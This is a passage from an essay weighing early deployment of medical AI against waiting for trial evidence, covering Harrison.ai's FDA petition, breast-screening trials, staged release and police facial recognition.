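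Staff shortages strengthen this argument. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033 and says that chest X-rays taken at night may go unread for a long time. The company sells software to address this problem and chose the top of the projected range, but the Thai figures show that the general problem is real.

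The product tested in a long trial may also be out of date by the time the trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. Vara updated its AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM. RSNA, which favours review before sale, accepts that keeping a model fixed can increase risk when patients and equipment change.

This objection is weaker than it first appears. MASAI produced useful results on detection well before the final analysis, and its findings on having one radiologist read low-risk mammograms may hold for later versions. A new version may also be worse than the old one, though it would be unreasonable to require a five-year trial for every update.

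Some problems appear only in use. No laboratory test would have predicted that German radiologists would switch viewers because of a zoom function, and it may take hundreds of thousands of patients before anyone notices a pattern in rare failures. These are good reasons to collect evidence during use, but they do not justify skipping the checks makers can do beforehand.

### Harrison.ai's petition

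Both arguments came before the FDA in a petition that Harrison.ai's representative submitted on 22 October 2025. The representative asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) clearance, the usual US review before sale. The four types are software for triage, detection, diagnosis of lesions that might be cancer, and combined detection and diagnosis.

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) sets out the terms of the exemption, which would have applied only to makers that already had a clearance. A maker of triage software would have needed an earlier clearance for triage, while a maker of any of the other three types would have needed one for any of those three. A company with approved software for marking lung nodules could therefore have sold a new product for diagnosing breast lesions without FDA review. In exchange, it would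 have had to monitor performance after sale, provide more information and sell only to sites that trained their users. Existing technical requirements would have stayed in force.

AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petition referred to a "try-first" culture for AI. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that rival makers Lunit and Quibim supported the exemption. Lunit said that repeated reviews of experienced makers add a lot of cost but little safety. Another maker, RevealDx, opposed the exemption, as did a patients' group and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations.

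RSNA asked the FDA to refuse, arguing that success with one product is weak evidence of success with the next, because mammograms and brain scans differ in their physics, patients and typical faults. It preferred that the FDA require predetermined change control plans and let radiologists, as well as manufacturers, report problems to the agency.

The American College of Radiology (2026) did not reject the proposed exemption outright. Its members worried that hospitals would inherit the work of checking new products without extra payment under US rules. If the FDA granted the exemption, the college wanted makers to publish a summary of each product and sell only to sites that joined an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in this condition. A registry would make monitoring much stronger, though a small practice would still have to find staff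 to take part.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments opposed it. The agency said that an earlier clearance does not prove that a maker is competent to develop a different product. It also objected that the petition gave it no way to assess each maker's monitoring plan.

The FDA can exempt a device if users can readily detect harmful changes in it before anyone is hurt. The petition claimed that radiologists can do this by looking at the images. One of the FDA's points in refusing the petition was that, in breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. The evidence on automation bias supports the FDA's position.

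Over several years, the FDA put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. The FDA cites this as evidence that experienced makers still need review, while Harrison.ai cites it as evidence that the FDA asks for the wrong tests. To decide between them, one would need to know what happened after the holds. If makers usually had to improve their software or narrow its use, the reviews protected patients, but if they only repeated a study in a different format, Harrison.ai's criticism has some merit.

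Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of studies of radiologists using it, arguing that clinicians routinely verify AI recommendations. This is its weakest proposal, because the radiologist studies measure whether clinicians verify those recommendations successfully. Its request that the FDA give more weight to data from other countries is better. MASAI took place in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, and ignoring such studies would be wasteful, provided the maker also tests its product on American patients and scanners.

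The FDA was right to refuse, because the exemption would have depended on a company's record instead of the evidence for each product. But the refusal does not show that the FDA now requires the right evidence in its reviews. The company also fairly complains that the FDA does not systematically track how often makers remove useful functions to get through review.

### Where the two sides part

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the probability that a model is better than existing care, g the yearly gain if it is, and h the yearly harm if it is worse. A trial would take W years. If the hospital starts now and the model is worse, it needs T years to notice and withdraw it. Starting now does less expected harm than waiting if:

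p × g × W > (1 − p) × h × T

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, and the model would lead it to find either 100 more cancers a year or 100 fewer. If there is an 80% chance that the model is better, waiting for a three-year trial would mean an expected 0.8 × 100 × 3 = 240 cancers found late or not at all. Starting now would mean an expected 0.2 × 100 × T, where T is the number of years a failure would last, so starting now is better unless T is more than 12. If the chance is only 50%, the limit drops to three years. A failure could last that long, because interval cancers take about two years to appear and a programme that had cut its staff could easily need another year to reverse course.

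T depends on how easily a deployment can be reversed and how well it is monitored. A hospital might detect a serious failure in collapsed-lung software within weeks, so early use of that software is easier to defend than early use of cancer-screening software. People who trust monitoring expect T to be short, while RSNA expects it to be long.

The baseline determines g and h. A moderately accurate model may help a hospital where night-time X-rays wait until morning, but it may worsen care in a programme where two specialists read every image. The shortage argument also fits the petition less well than it seems to, because the petition would have restricted sales to sites with users qualified to read the images unaided, so the software could not have replaced an absent radiologist.

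The value of p is the hardest to estimate reliably, because before a trial it often comes from the maker's own tests on stored images. Those tests tend to overstate a model's performance, as the drop in performance at new hospitals shows, so an 80% chance based only on them deserves little trust.

The formula also adds one person's gain to another person's loss. That may be acceptable when everyone involved has a similar chance of either, but the formula does not account for who suffers from the errors.

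### Releasing a system in stages

A hospital can increase a model's influence step by step, requiring evidence from each step before taking the next. Much of the dispute rests on the assumption that a hospital must either withhold a model or use it everywhere.

| Stage in breast screening | What it can reveal | Who faces a new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test on stored images with known outcomes | Poor accuracy on past patients | Nobody |
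| Silent running on new images | Rejected images, slow connections, errors on local scanners | Nobody, if staff do not see the results |
| Alerts after the radiologist's own reading | Extra cancers and extra false alarms | Women recalled because of an alert |
| Random assignment to one reader with AI or two without | More interval cancers than under existing care | Women in the AI group |
| Wider use with monitoring | Rare failures and problems at new sites | Everyone screened |

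*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British evaluation that tested AI first on the stored images of 25,000 women from each screening service, then in a technical trial on new patients. The researchers followed the women's records for up to 39 months. Because local databases were missing some interval cancers, they added known cases until the rate in each service's data matched the rate it had reported. Without that correction, software that missed those cancers would have appeared more accurate than it was.

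PRAIM shows why the steps should depend on how much influence the model has. Its safety net only prompted a radiologist to look again, so the main danger was an unnecessary recall. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the films tagged normal, reading would have fallen by 57% and the programme would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. That is encouraging, but the 20 are only the cancers that radiologists found in films already labelled normal, which they read more quickly than the rest. Only follow-up will show how many cancers both the radiologists and the software missed, and a programme should have that number before it stops reading those films.

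A staged release can also serve as a trial. If 12 clinics cannot all install the software at once, the programme can draw lots for the order and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison. When the maker updates the model, the hospital can repeat the first two stages in a few weeks and run a new trial only when a change gives the software a larger role.

The method works only if the hospital sets its limits beforehand and keeps enough staff to go back. People can still disagree about how much evidence each stage needs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when silent running would be sufficient. It might be sufficient for triage software that only reorders a queue, if the hospital also checks how long unflagged patients wait. Software that reports scans on its own would need further testing, because silent running doesn't show how the department copes without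 a second reading.

### Patients and passers-by

In cancer screening, the possible benefits and harms fall largely on the same person. The software may lead to a needless biopsy for a woman, but it may also find her cancer early. She can weigh the two and decline to attend. A screening programme can reasonably offer her a promising system before every doubt is settled, if she knows the system is new and the programme tracks what happens to her.

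A passer-by who is not on a watchlist gains nothing directly when a camera scans her face. She may benefit if the police catch someone dangerous, but so may a resident who never passes the camera, and only the passer-by risks a false match. A high number of arrests does not compensate her for that risk. The risk may also differ between groups, as it did for Black women at one threshold in the Corsight test.

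Some police uses need no stronger evidence than some medical ones. A two-minute conversation in the street does less harm than a missed cancer, and victims of crime also have a claim to protection. But more arrests do not justify raising a police force's limit on wrongful stops. The case for early use is very weak when a match could lead to a warrant and months in jail.

Silent trials, in which the software runs but nobody acts on its output, raise a problem in public surveillance that they do not raise in hospitals. A hospital can run a model on scans it has already taken for patients' own care without leaving anyone worse off. A police force that scans a crowd is still collecting the faces of people who did not agree to take part, even if it ignores the alerts. Police should therefore test the software on volunteers first, and scan the public only after it has passed those tests.
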